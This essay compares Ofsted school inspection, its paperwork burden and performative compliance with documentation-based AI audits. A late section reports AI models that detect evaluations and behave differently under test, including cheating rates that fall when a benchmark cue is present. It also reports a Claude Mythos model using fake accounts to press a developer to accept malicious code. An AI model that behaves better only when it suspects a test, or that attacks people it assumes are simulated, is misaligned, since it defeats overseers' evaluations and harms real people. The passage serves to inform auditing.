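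Some burden is justified, since outsiders can check very little unless someone writes things down for them. Paperwork that even the inspectors did not ask for is harder to defend.

### How paperwork outgrows the rules

The teaching union ATL argued in a Tes commentary that inspectors varied so much that school leaders could not predict what they would want to see, so leaders made teachers produce "mountains of duplicated evidence". ATL had an interest in blaming Ofsted, but its reasoning is plausible because, as Freedman points out, school leaders can lose their jobs after a bad verdict.

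The headteacher then asks for more paperwork than the risk justifies, partly because other people do most of the work. Suppose 40 teachers each spend an hour a week writing up lesson plans that they would otherwise keep in their heads. Over 39 working weeks that is 1,560 hours a year, or more than 6,000 hours between inspections four years apart. The headteacher works almost none of those hours but gets some protection against an awkward question. In interviews for the Department for Education's *Exploring teacher workload*, just over half of participants said the pressure on them came from senior leaders' high expectations, though they recognised that the leaders were often responding to demands such as Ofsted's.

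Consultants who sell mock inspections add to schools' paperwork. A consultant who finds nothing missing has given the school little for its money, so the safest advice is usually to write more down.

Finally, schools copy whichever school has the most paperwork. This probably helped spread "deep marking", in which a teacher writes detailed comments on a piece of work, the pupil writes a reply, and the teacher checks the reply. The review group on marking found that neither Ofsted nor the government had ever required it. But Ofsted had praised particular marking methods in some inspection reports, and other schools felt they should adopt them.

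The same could easily happen with AI audits. Once a few technical files have passed under the AI Act, consultants will use them as templates. If a successful file runs to 400 pages, a developer cannot tell which of them the assessor cared about and will be tempted to reproduce them all.

### What teachers said in 2014

The government ran an online survey called the Workload Challenge in October and November 2014 and received 43,832 responses. Gibson, Oliver and Dennison (2015) analysed 1,685 of them in *Workload Challenge*, taking every tenth response from people who had answered all three open questions. When asked about unnecessary and unproductive tasks, 56% mentioned recording and analysing data, 53% mentioned excessive marking, and 38% mentioned detailed lesson or weekly plans. When asked where the work came from, 53% blamed accountability or the perceived pressures of Ofsted, and 51%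 blamed tasks set by their own school's leaders.

These figures can't show how common the problem was among all teachers, because people chose whether to respond and the question invited complaints. The explanations are more useful. Many teachers said the tasks themselves were necessary. They objected to the level of detail (63%), duplication (45%) and bureaucracy (41%). One primary teacher's school had bought an online pupil-tracking system, but staff still had to copy its data by hand into four or five formats each term. A secondary teacher was not allowed to enter a result lower than the previous half-term's, so the records could not show a pupil falling behind.

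Data work took less time than marking or planning, according to the Workload Advisory Group, but teachers most often called it wasteful because they didn't know what it was for. The Independent Teacher Workload Review Group's *Eliminating unnecessary workload associated with data management* (2016) used the term "gold plating" for collecting data just in case someone asks. It traced the habit partly to Ofsted's former practice of looking for evidence of pupils' progress within a single lesson, which pushed schools to measure progress lesson by lesson.

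### Whether it helped to say "we do not need this"

Ofsted tried to remove the uncertainty. The Department for Education's *Reducing teacher workload* records that Ofsted published a list in October 2014 of what inspectors do and do not expect to see, and put a revised version into its 2015 handbook. The handbook told schools that Ofsted did not require individual lesson plans, a particular amount of marking, written records of spoken feedback, or data in any special format. Ofsted then publicised this through social media, short films and the teaching unions (Ofsted, 2016).

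By 2017, 81% of teachers knew that Ofsted did not require individual lesson plans, according to Ofsted's *Progress but a lot of work still to do* (2017). The figure was still 81% when Ofsted (2018) surveyed 1,002 teachers, and it was 89% when Ofsted (2019) surveyed another 1,007.

Teachers' expectations changed much less. In 2018, 54% thought an inspection would mean "a huge amount of unnecessary extra work", and in 2019, 51% did. With samples of this size, that drop could easily be chance. Only 11% of teachers in 2019 still believed that Ofsted required lesson plans, so at least 40% of all teachers (51 − 11) did not believe this but expected a huge amount of unnecessary work anyway.

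Getting Ofsted's message to senior staff may have reduced the unnecessary work teachers expected. In 2018, a fifth of teachers said the message had not reached their school's leaders or staffroom at all, and 71% of that group expected a huge amount of unnecessary work. The overall figure was 54%, which implies a rate of about 50% among the other teachers. Leaders who ignored Ofsted's messages may have been more demanding in other ways too, so the message may not account for the whole gap. Even if it does, about half the teachers in the better-informed schools still expected the extra work.

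These surveys asked what teachers expected, not how long they worked. The Department for Education's *WLTL Wave 4 research report* has average weekly hours up to 2025:

| | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Teachers, all work** | 54.4 | 49.5 | 48.7 | 49.4 | 48.1 | 46.9 |
| **Teachers, classroom teaching only** | 21.6 | 21.3 | 22.3 | 22.6 | 22.0 | 21.9 |
| **School leaders, all work** | 60.5 | 55.1 | 56.8 | 57.4 | 56.6 | 55.5 |

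Between 2016 and 2019, teachers' hours fell by 4.9 a week, while classroom teaching fell by only 0.3. Nearly all of the reduction was in marking, planning, data, meetings and other work outside lessons, as we would expect if schools had cut unnecessary paperwork. The figures for these two years come from a different survey than those for later years, so comparisons between them need some caution.

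Ofsted's campaign may deserve some of the credit. But the government was also pressing schools to cut workload in the same years, and every school could hear Ofsted's message, so there is no comparison group. In 2025, half of teachers and middle leaders still said they spent too much time on data, down from 53% a year earlier. School leaders, who deal with inspectors most directly, worked about as long in 2025 as in 2019.

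Schools had several reasons to keep producing lesson plans after Ofsted said it did not need them. The Independent Teacher Workload Review Group's *Eliminating unnecessary workload around planning and teaching resources* (2016) found that schools also used the plans as evidence for staff appraisals and performance-related pay, which Ofsted could not change by dropping its own use of them. Many schools were still showing inspectors huge folders of plans after Ofsted had advised in its handbook that this was unnecessary. In a National Education Union survey reported by Education Business, only 25% of primary teachers and 18% of secondary teachers had seen their school review its approach to planning, while about 45% had seen changes to marking.

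More recently, over half of teachers and leaders told the National Foundation for Educational Research that their school had revised its policies on marking, planning and data in the past year, according to Tes. But *Workload reduction in schools in England* describes schools where problems persisted after such changes, often because of what staff thought Ofsted required.

The data review group had warned that people in authority had to treat gold plating as harmful and stop rewarding it, not just say they no longer needed the data. Ofsted did some of this by monitoring its own inspection reports and sending some back for rewriting.

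Ofsted's current framework shows how easily the paperwork burden returns. According to Northumberland Education's *Evaluation areas*, schools do not have to complete a formal self-evaluation against the inspection toolkit. A careful headteacher will probably work through the toolkit anyway before the planning call. The teachers' union NEU complains in *Navigating the Ofsted inspection framework* that the toolkits are long and place a significant burden on staff.

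AI regulators would find it harder to copy Ofsted's statements about which documents it does not require. Ofsted can do without lesson plans because its inspectors watch the lessons. A developer may also answer to the AI Office, a certification body, several American states and large customers, and none of them can say what the others will require. They could at least agree to accept the same test report in a common format, and an assessor could set a page limit and refuse to read past it.

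### Who pays for AI documentation

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that a provider would spend €6,000 to €7,000 to meet the requirements for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Verification might add another €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to between 5% and 9% of the system's value. A study for the Commission estimated that building a quality management system from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

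These estimates were forecasts about a draft law, and nobody can measure the real costs until the high-risk duties take effect. They also include testing and other work that a careful provider would do anyway, so they cover more than the burden alone.

These figures suggest that the cost will fall hardest on small firms. A company that sells fifty high-risk systems can spread one quality management system across all of them, at about €4,000 to €7,000 each. A start-up with a single €170,000 product could spend more on its management system than the product is worth. The simplified technical file for smaller firms should help, but they still need someone who understands the rules well enough to fill it in.

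A certification body can quote its fee for ISO/IEC 42001 certification in advance. Companies probably spend more on the time of the staff who write policies, gather records and sit through interviews, but they have little reason to publish that figure.

Organisations that use AI but don't build it can face costs too. New York's hiring law requires employers to obtain an audit, even though the vendor that built the tool knows far more about it. If every customer commissions its own audit of the same product, together they pay many times for nearly the same information.

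For the largest developers, these sums are trivial. They are more likely to run short of people who understand a new model well enough to describe its risks, and reformatting tables takes those people away from testing it. The comparison with schools partly fails here, because teachers usually have to write their own lesson plans, while a large company can hire compliance staff to write its file. This protects the engineers' time, but the staff writing the file are less directly involved in the work.

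### Whether files keep up with models

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) notes that the leading companies release new models every few weeks or months. Suppose a developer replaces its main model every six weeks and an auditor reviews its file once a year. Test results for the model in use on the day of the review would describe the current model for about 12% of the year (6 ÷ 52). The sections on staff roles and incident reporting should stay accurate longer, since those change more slowly.

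Published research on AI has not kept pace with new models. Gringras and Salahshoor compared the models in 12,668 academic papers with the best one available at the time of testing, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The median gap was 10.45 points and was growing by about four points a year. For comparison, the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the much newer Claude Opus 4.5 is 7.9 points. In the 746 papers that stated when the tests took place, the median gap was only 3.52 points, so the exact size of the lag is uncertain.

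Developers should do better than academics, because they have access to their models before anyone else and don't have to wait for a journal. Europe's code of practice also ties their reports to each release rather than to a yearly cycle. But frequent deadlines make it tempting to reuse the previous risk assessment and change only the model's name.

Readers could spot outdated results more easily if every result came with the exact model version, test date and settings. Academic papers often omit these details. Only 18.4% of the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor examined in full gave the date of testing, and only 21.2% of those on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. These details take minutes to record at the time, can be impossible to recover later, and would help an auditor more than another fifty pages of policy.

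More paperwork doesn't guarantee more disclosure. Gringras and Salahshoor, citing the 2026 AI Index, report that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers reveal about their models, fell from 58 to 40. Tougher scoring might explain some of the fall.

### When a language model writes the file

Language models can now draft most of these documents. This helps honest developers, whose engineers can give a model their notes and test results and get back a file in the required format. It could help small firms most, because they can't afford a compliance department.

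Using a language model to write the file also helps careless developers. A long, consistent file used to be some evidence of care, because it took longer to invent a safety process than to describe a real one. Suppose a careful developer needs 100 hours to write its file, a careless one needs 400, and each would spend up to 300 hours to get a certificate. Only the careful developer applies. If a language model cuts the work by 90%, they need 10 hours and 40 hours. The careless developer still has to work four times as long, but 40 hours is well under its limit, so both apply and the auditor receives two polished files.

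These numbers are invented, and some penalties for lying, such as fines, are just as large when a machine drafts the false statement. But a careless developer can avoid lying outright by submitting pages of accurate generalities about monitoring risks and reviewing safeguards, which take almost no effort to produce and are very hard to prove false.

Schools had a mild version of this problem before language models. One secondary teacher in the Workload Challenge typed up common marking comments and printed them as stickers, which saved about an hour on each set of books. Someone criticised the stickers as impersonal, although the teacher still chose each comment to suit the pupil. A reader of the marked book could not tell whether the teacher had chosen a sticker carefully or grabbed the nearest one.

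Auditors can use language models too, for example to find contradictions in a long file. A developer can run the same check first and remove the contradictions without changing its product. If the auditor also relies on a machine-written summary, the file might pass without anyone at either company having read all of it.

A bad file may become more informative, however, because a developer that submits a muddled risk assessment, or none, has less of an excuse when anyone can produce a tidy one in an afternoon. Auditors should give little credit for length and polish and look for evidence that is hard to produce without doing the work, such as test results they can reproduce.

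### Writing as a way of thinking

The best argument for making people write these documents themselves is that it forces them to think. Members of a safety team may believe they agree about when to halt a release until they have to write down the exact test result that would trigger a halt. If one member writes 5% and another writes 20%, the exercise was worth the time even if no auditor ever sees the page. A language model would have filled in a reasonable number, and the team might never have discovered the disagreement.

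The planning review group took a similar view of teaching. It called lesson planning "a thinking process, at the heart of teaching", and accepted that a written plan can contribute to it. It saw good reasons to ask for more detailed plans from trainees than from experienced teachers, and thought an occasional detailed plan could help colleagues discuss a teacher's choices. But it did not want detailed plans as a daily or weekly routine. It found that the plan too often became the product that managers checked, even though a plan could not show what had happened in the lesson.

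The argument holds best when the people who will make a decision write the assessment beforehand and a knowledgeable colleague will challenge it. It is also stronger for a new kind of risk than for another update to a familiar product. It fails if a compliance officer writes the assessment after the launch date is fixed, because by then an awkward discovery only causes trouble for the person who made it. One primary teacher in the Workload Challenge mostly described losing the weekend, with weekly plans due by 5pm on Saturday and suggestions returned on Sunday evening, though the teacher may have learned something from the feedback.

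Engineers can still think through the risks when a language model writes the final document. An engineer could write a rough assessment, argue about it with colleagues, and then let the model put it into the required format. But the auditor would receive much the same document from a company where nobody had thought about the risks. To tell the companies apart, the auditor could ask the people who approved the release to explain the main risks without consulting the file, and to name something they changed because of the assessment.

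## Performative compliance

Auditors ask for documents to learn how an organisation works, but the organisation mostly wants to pass the audit. Performative compliance is activity meant to make an organisation look compliant to an inspector, whether or not its practice changes.

### Fraud, gaming and sincere preparation

Suppose inspectors want to know how well schools deal with bullying. A school that invents records of meetings with parents has committed fraud. A school that removes the box where pupils report bullying anonymously is gaming, because the number of reports will fall while the bullying continues. A school that writes a polished new policy the week before the visit and never shows it to staff is engaging in performative compliance. If the policy then stays on the website for three years while teachers handle bullying in their own way, policy and practice are decoupled. Decoupling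 can also happen innocently, when staff gradually stop following a policy that was once accurate.

Another school might hear that inspectors are coming, notice that its bullying procedure is confusing, and fix it. This is sincere preparation, even though the visit prompted it. One way to tell sincere preparation from performance is to ask what staff would drop if the inspectors cancelled. They would keep the improved procedure but drop a policy written only to impress them. In practice, people often want both to improve the school and to impress inspectors.

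*School governance through performance-based accountability*, a review of 133 studies, makes a similar distinction for exams. Showing pupils the format of a test makes the results more accurate, because they no longer lose marks for misunderstanding the instructions. But teachers who spend months on little but the test's content raise marks without teaching the wider subject. Likewise, an AI developer can reasonably fix a fault that stops its model from reading a safety test properly. But if the developer trains the model on the test questions, a good score reveals little about how the model handles anything else.

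In *Side effects of school inspection; motivations and contexts for strategic responses*, Ehren, Jones and Perryman sort the side effects of inspection partly by intent, building on earlier work by De Wolf and Janssens. Intended strategic behaviour is what staff do on purpose to get a better verdict. It includes fraud, gaming, misrepresentation and window dressing, which means adopting procedures to look better even though they have no effect on teaching. Their example of misrepresentation is a school keeping weak pupils out of the exams it is judged on.

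Unintended strategic behaviour is a drift towards whatever inspectors assess. A school may stop trying new teaching methods because the inspection framework does not reward them, or neglect subjects that inspectors rarely look at. Ehren and her co-authors classify stress, fear and extra workload separately because these are harms to staff rather than ways of getting a better grade.

The boundaries between the scheme's categories are loose. Introducing self-evaluation only to satisfy inspectors counts as unintended behaviour, but it looks just as much like window dressing. The distinction is still useful for AI audits. A developer may train its model hard against the harms its auditor tests for and neglect the rest without being dishonest. Its documentation can then be accurate but still give a poor idea of how safe the model is.

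### Hard cases

A teacher might practise a lesson several times before inspectors watch it. If the practice leads to a clearer way of explaining fractions, pupils will benefit for years. If the class has already had the lesson and knows the answers, the inspectors are watching a rehearsed performance. Most cases probably fall somewhere between, such as a real lesson that took four hours to plan instead of one. The extra planning is performative, but nothing the inspectors see is false. They are misled only if they assume that the teacher plans every lesson this carefully. An AI auditor could make the same mistake if a developer spends weeks tuning a model's settings for an evaluation and then gives customers different ones.

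Records written up late are harder to classify. Suppose a teacher phones a pupil's parents about bullying on Monday and writes a note of the call on Thursday because inspectors are due on Friday. The note is accurate, and it is honest if dated Thursday. Backdating it to Monday would be a small fraud, since it would falsely suggest that the teacher keeps records promptly. Writing the note is part of the teacher's job if a colleague will need it when the bullying starts again, but it is performative if only an inspector will ever read it, even though the note is accurate.

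A late record is also weaker evidence than one made at the time. An engineer who writes up a safety decision after a model's release already knows whether anything went wrong, and may remember the reasoning as more careful than it was.

A policy adopted performatively, to satisfy inspectors, can later become an accurate description of what staff do. For example, a headteacher might copy a marking policy from another school, and a year later a new deputy might find it, like it, and persuade everyone to follow it.

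Whether compliance is performative depends on the motive behind it, but an auditor mostly needs to know whether the document is accurate. Accuracy is also usually easier to check, because staff can show an auditor what they do, but the auditor has to take their word for why. Motive matters more when the auditor wants to predict what will happen after the visit.

### A school that learned to perform

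Perryman spent time in an English secondary school, called Northgate in the research. It was in special measures, the worst inspection verdict. Teachers decided that the best way out was to act as if inspectors were always watching, so that they and their pupils would be used to it when the inspectors arrived. The school left special measures, and Ofsted inspected it again within two years, with eight weeks' notice under the rules of the time.

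Ehren and colleagues describe how Northgate used those weeks. Staff had a training day to work on lesson plans for Ofsted, which all had to follow the same format. They rehearsed meetings, including the first morning briefing that the 13 inspectors would attend. The lead inspector had asked for the work of six pupils in each year, two each of higher, middle and lower ability, and staff looked for low achievers' books that "aren't too low". About 20 of the most troublesome pupils spent the inspection week on residential or day trips.

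The school also had to write a self-evaluation. A visiting governor who knew Ofsted advised the senior team to name strengths without overplaying them and to discuss weaknesses alongside planned improvements. The governor called this a game, but an honest team with a sensible plan might have written much the same document, so a reader could not tell from it whether the team was playing the game or reporting honestly.

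One manager at Northgate said afterwards that it was "too easy to fool Ofsted". This evidence comes from one school, inspected under rules that Ofsted has since replaced, and Perryman could not show what grade the school would have received without the staging. Some of the tricks would be harder now that inspectors pick the pupils themselves and a school has only a day to arrange a trip.

Older surveys suggest that inspectors often got an unrepresentative view of schools. In one by Fitz-Gibbon and Stephenson-Forster, 81% of headteachers said inspectors had not seen the school in its normal state. In another, by Brimblecombe and colleagues, a third of teachers said the inspector had not seen a typical lesson. Neither figure measures deception, because nervous teachers may teach differently without meaning to. Some teachers also chose safer lessons in which they did most of the talking, so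 inspectors may have seen worse teaching than usual.

When newspapers reported tricks like these in 2012, Ofsted replied that it had inspected more than 5,500 schools in the previous year and heard of only a handful of possible cases. It added that inspectors would notice sudden changes in attendance or staffing. The low number of reports is less reassuring than it sounds, because staff have little reason to report a trick that worked. An anonymous science teacher wrote on an online forum about being sent to a struggling school during its inspection and introduced to the inspectors by a deputy as acting head of science. By this account, the inspectors learned the truth only because the teacher told them.

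### What headteachers admitted

*The unintended consequences of school inspection* (Jones, Tymms and colleagues, 2017) reports on a survey of headteachers in seven European countries, conducted from 2011. The researchers received 2,325 responses, and 1,122 headteachers answered all five questions about side effects. The table gives the share who agreed with three of the statements. The researchers classed England and the Netherlands as high-pressure systems; Sweden, Ireland and the Czech Republic as medium; and Switzerland and Austria as low.

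| | Inspection narrowed our curriculum and teaching | Our documents made the school look better than it is | Preparation is mainly writing down procedures and gathering data |
|---|---|---|---|
| **England** | 40% | 10% | 46% |
| **Netherlands** | 51% | 15% | 52% |
| **Sweden** | 9% | 2% | 79% |
| **Ireland** | 12% | 14% | 37% |
| **Czech Republic** | 19% | 2% | 84% |
| **Switzerland** | 5% | 8% | 70% |
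| **Austria** | 2% | 7% | 46% |
| **All** | 15% | 7% | 58% |

Narrowing was much more common in the two high-pressure countries. The Czech figure of 19% looks like a misprint, because it is incompatible with the average and spread of the answers printed beside it. Those imply a lower figure, which would make the pattern clearer.

Misrepresentation was less closely linked to pressure. Austria and Switzerland had higher shares of headteachers reporting it than Sweden, and Jones and colleagues found no association between pressure and average misrepresentation scores. They note that three of the four systems with the most pressure had the highest shares, but the Dutch figure of 15% represents only about seven of 46 headteachers.

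Overall, 7% of headteachers agreed that the latest documents and figures sent to inspectors gave a more positive picture than the reality. A headteacher could agree after inventing test scores or after describing a dull science department as "developing", so the 7% doesn't show how many invented data. Headteachers may also have been reluctant to admit to either, which would make 7% too low.

The researchers tried to check for honesty by comparing headteachers' answers with those of their own teachers on a different question, about whether the head discouraged new teaching methods. In 80% of cases the two answers were within one point of each other on a five-point scale. This is weak evidence of honesty, because most people gave low scores. If both groups answered as English headteachers did, with an average of 2.15 and 9% agreeing, a headteacher and a teacher paired at random would match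 that closely about three-quarters of the time.

Researchers can look for cheating without asking anyone to confess. Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt searched Chicago test results for suspicious answer patterns and jumps in scores, and estimated that teachers had cheated in 4–5% of classrooms. AI auditors could similarly look for developers whose models do far better on published tests than on new questions of the same difficulty.

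Heavy record-keeping had no clear connection with pressure. More than three-quarters of Swedish and Czech headteachers said that preparation was mainly paperwork, compared with about half in England and the Netherlands. Jones and colleagues suggest that the Czech result reflects inspectors' focus on whether schools follow the regulations. The statement that headteachers agreed with referred to procedures "that are in place in the school", so they were describing a burden, not admitting to pretence.

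The comparison covers only seven countries, and England and the Netherlands also rely heavily on national tests, which can narrow teaching on their own. Response rates ranged from 4% of Irish primary schools to 77% of Austrian secondary schools. Still, it seems likely that organizations will produce a lot of documents for an audit based mainly on them, even if little depends on the result.

### Completed forms and unchanged schools

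An experiment in India provides evidence of what can happen when officials judge a programme by its paperwork, and that evidence is better than any survey's. The state of Madhya Pradesh introduced school assessments, detailed ratings and improvement plans tailored to each school. In *Improving Public Sector Management at Scale*, Muralidharan and Singh (2020) could measure the effects because 1,774 randomly chosen schools took part first.

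Nearly every school completed its assessment, and the ratings were informative. But the programme had no effect on how the schools functioned or how much their pupils learned. It did not change anyone's incentives, so teachers had no new reason to act on the plans. In interviews, local officials mostly described more reporting and paperwork.

The authorities still regarded the programme as a success, and India expanded it to more than 600,000 schools. This may be because officials could look up how many schools had finished their assessments but not how much lessons had improved. The state's programme remained ineffective after the expansion.

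The ratings were informative, and a headteacher may have sincerely intended to carry out an improvement plan but lacked the money or authority to do so. Auditors who look only for false documents may therefore miss accurate ones that leave practice unchanged. A regulator that counts how many AI developers have published a safety framework is measuring the same kind of thing as the Indian officials did.

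Test records might not have corrected the officials' view either. Singh had separately compared official records of pupils' achievement in India with independent tests. According to CASI's introduction to Singh's lecture *Improving Public Sector Management at Scale*, the official scores were severely inflated, most of all for the weakest pupils.

### Rituals of verification

A sociological theory from long before the Indian experiment fits these findings. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many of their departments, job titles and written procedures because people expect a proper organisation to have them. These formal structures bring legitimacy, and with it money and support, even if they don't improve the organisation's work.

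Formal structures sometimes get in the way, since a general rule will suit some cases badly. Meyer and Rowan thought organisations cope by decoupling, which means that organisations keep the formal structure for outsiders to see, let staff do the job as they think best, and avoid inspecting the results too closely. Everyone assumes everyone else is acting in good faith.

On this account, decoupling is not always harmful. A teacher who ignores a bad lesson-plan template may teach better as a result. An engineer may also be right to ignore a badly written safety procedure, but an auditor who reads that procedure will then misunderstand how the company manages risk.

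Michael Power applied similar ideas to auditing in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). Auditors can rarely check all of an organisation's work, so they check the systems it uses to control that work. The organisation then builds systems that auditors can check easily. Power called the resulting audits rituals of verification because they can reassure the public without anyone learning much about the quality of the work. When an audit fails to prevent a scandal, people usually ask for more audits. ISO/IEC 42001 certification is close to what Power described, because it covers how a company manages AI and not the models themselves.

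Power described two ways auditing can go wrong. In decoupling, the organisation satisfies the auditors with a separate set of activities and carries on as before. In colonisation, the auditors' priorities take over the work. Northgate seems to have experienced both: teachers performed all the time while they were in special measures, then put on a show for the next inspection. The narrowing that English and Dutch headteachers reported looks like colonisation, and the Indian improvement plans look like decoupling.

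The theory can explain opposite findings a little too easily. If a school's documents do not match its practice, that is decoupling, and if they match too well, that could be colonisation. The theory therefore gives little idea of when an audit will help. Some inspections do help. Hussain found that English primary schools improved after failing an inspection, with little sign that they had gamed the tests. Meyer, Rowan and Power give auditors good reason to check for a gap between documents and practice, but not to assume one exists.

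### Audit washing

Audit washing means using a weak or misdirected audit to make an inadequate system look trustworthy. An organisation can do this without forging anything, for example by commissioning an audit of the part most likely to pass and advertising the result as if it covered the whole system.

Critics accused HireVue, which sells hiring software, of something like this in 2021, after it announced that an outside audit had found its assessments fair. Alex Engler, then a researcher at the Brookings Institution, read the audit and objected in *Fast Company* that it covered only one use of the software. It did not examine the features that had drawn the most criticism, such as the analysis of applicants' faces, which HireVue said it had stopped using. The auditors may have carefully answered the question they were given, but an applicant who saw only the announcement would not have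 known how narrow that question was.

A 2014 privacy case provides firmer evidence of missing checks. TRUSTe sold seals that websites displayed to show they protected visitors' data, and it told the public that it rechecked every certified company each year. According to the US Federal Trade Commission, TRUSTe skipped this check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. It agreed to pay $200,000 to settle the case.

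More recent allegations concern Delve, a San Francisco start-up that sells software to automate compliance with security and privacy standards. Its customers included AI companies such as Lovable, which makes a coding tool. In March 2026 an anonymous writer called DeepDelver, who claimed to have worked for a former client, accused Delve of faking compliance. In the post *Delve*, the writer alleges that clients received forms already filled in and only had to click "save", that Delve drafted the auditors' tests and conclusions for them, and that the audit firms approved the results without real checks.

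Sherry reported in *The Delve scandal*, an article in the business magazine Inc., that the allegations against Delve included inventing evidence of board meetings and tests that never took place. Sherry also reported that technology companies were distancing themselves from Delve. Delve did not respond to Inc. but denied the accusations on its blog. According to The American Bazaar, Delve called the post accusing it "misleading" and said the post contained "a number of inaccurate claims".

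In a further statement on 4 April, Delve said that cybersecurity and forensic investigations had prevented it from commenting earlier. Delve and its backer Y Combinator have also parted ways, according to Infinity Compliance, which cites a report in the Economic Times. The split does not prove the allegations, because an investor may drop a company to protect its own reputation. News reports that repeat an anonymous post do not confirm its claims.

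If the allegations are true, whoever invented minutes of a board meeting committed fraud, and a client that adopted a security policy without reading it, just to get a certificate, engaged in performative compliance. Another client may have sincerely believed that Delve had done the checks, which would make it a victim.

Ready-made evidence would be hard to spot in a single file, but comparing fifty clients' files might reveal the same sentences in all of them. A regulator that collects AI audit files could easily make this comparison. Shared wording would prove little by itself, since honest companies use templates too, but it would be a good reason to ask a director what the board disagreed about at the meeting recorded in the minutes.

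### Models that suspect a test

At Northgate, people performed for the inspectors. An AI audit can be misleading even if everyone at the company is honest, because the model itself may act differently when it detects signs of a test.

Before 2015, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and reduced pollution until the test was over. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software to do this, but an AI model can develop such behaviour during training without its developer intending or knowing it. The developer could then report the test results in good faith.

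The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models before release. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as intended), so the tests evidently did not look like ordinary use.

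The 96% figure does not show that the model was sure, or that it behaved differently. A person can wonder whether a phone call is a prank and still answer politely. The figure also doesn't show how often the model has the same suspicion in ordinary use, which matters too.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model misbehaves in 0.5% of tasks when it suspects a test and in 5% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of an auditor's tasks, the auditor will measure a rate of about 0.7% (0.96 × 0.5% + 0.04 × 5%). If it suspects a test in only 10% of its real work, the true rate there is about 4.6%, more than six times as high. But if it suspects a test in 96% of its real work too, the auditor's figure is right. An auditor therefore needs to know how much suspicion changes the model's behaviour and how often the model suspects a test in its real work.

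Anthropic has published figures that come closer to measuring the effect on behaviour. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, an automated judge found internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company does not estimate how the model's behaviour changed, or even whether it got better or worse. The complaint is reasonable because readers cannot correct a test score for the model's suspicion without knowing whether that suspicion raised or lowered the score.

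A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives some idea of how large the effect can be. peralice gave models a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without an opening line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%.

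peralice calls the work very tentative, and it took only a couple of days. The added line may also have worked partly as a hint about what the user wanted. But Fable 5.2 hardly cheated at all on most of the traps in a wider benchmark, and it still exploited a flaw in an ordinary programming task that nobody had built as a trap. If this pattern holds more widely, a file full of results from recognisable traps would make the model look more honest than it is.

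Suspicion can also accompany worse behaviour. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to accept malicious code during an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

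Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because a model that attacks whenever it thinks the people involved aren't real will sometimes be wrong about that. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or to awareness of the test.

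School inspectors can reduce staged behavior by arriving with little or no warning, since staff need time to prepare. Surprise does not work on a model, which needs no preparation and can detect signs of a test in the task itself. An auditor could instead run the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test and publish both results, as in the Fable experiment. But if a model treats nearly every task as a likely test, it will behave much the same in both versions, so the comparison may miss most of the effect of testing on its behavior. Where privacy rules allow, the auditor should also compare the results with a random sample of the model's real work.

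## The consequences attached to a verdict

People perform for inspectors because something depends on the verdict. A bad inspection can cost a school its management, and a failed audit could cost an AI developer a market. A regulator might conclude that it only has to raise these stakes until everyone takes safety seriously. Experience with schools suggests a dilemma:

1. If nothing follows from a verdict, the institution can ignore it.
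2. If the consequences are severe, the institution has a reason to hide what the inspector most needs to know.
3. The higher the stakes, the more harm a mistaken verdict does.

If all three premises are true, higher stakes produce more action but worse evidence. The problem is most serious for documentation-based audits, because the people who have a reason to hide a fault also write the evidence.

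### Verdicts that institutions can ignore

The exam gains in the studies by Hussain and by Allen and Burgess came after failing verdicts, while the Indian schools that received informative ratings without consequences did not improve. Earlier research reviewed in *The possibilities and problematics of school evaluation* (2024) also found that schools change more after a negative verdict than after a positive one.

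This is a serious argument for high stakes. Pupils at a badly run school lose years they can't get back, and staff may need pressure to fix problems they have learned to live with. Many of Ofsted's critics accept part of this argument. ASCL, a union for school leaders, wants the government to review the inspection system but "fully" accepts the need for independent inspection.

But the failing schools also had return visits from inspectors. Staff may have worked harder because they feared for their jobs, or because they knew inspectors would come back. If the return visits caused most of the improvement, a regulator could keep them and drop the harsher penalties.

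### Reasons to hide a problem

*Independent wellbeing impact assessment of the revised Ofsted framework* (Mc Brearty, 2025) describes four possible consequences of a poor school inspection. The government may hand the school to a new trust, its governors may dismiss the headteacher, parents may move their children and the funding that comes with them, and teachers may become harder to recruit. A headteacher who tells inspectors about a weakness risks all of these consequences.

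It is less clear how often this makes headteachers dishonest. In the seven-country survey by Jones and colleagues, headteachers under more pressure were not clearly more likely to admit to misleading documents. But they also had more reason to deny it, so the comparison could miss a real effect.

Mc Brearty, who runs a mental health charity for education staff, spoke to 77 people for the assessment, which Ofsted commissioned. They expected many school leaders to start building a trail of evidence before anyone knew what inspectors would want. Ofsted had given assurances that it wanted no extra work, but many leaders saw these as "gaslighting".

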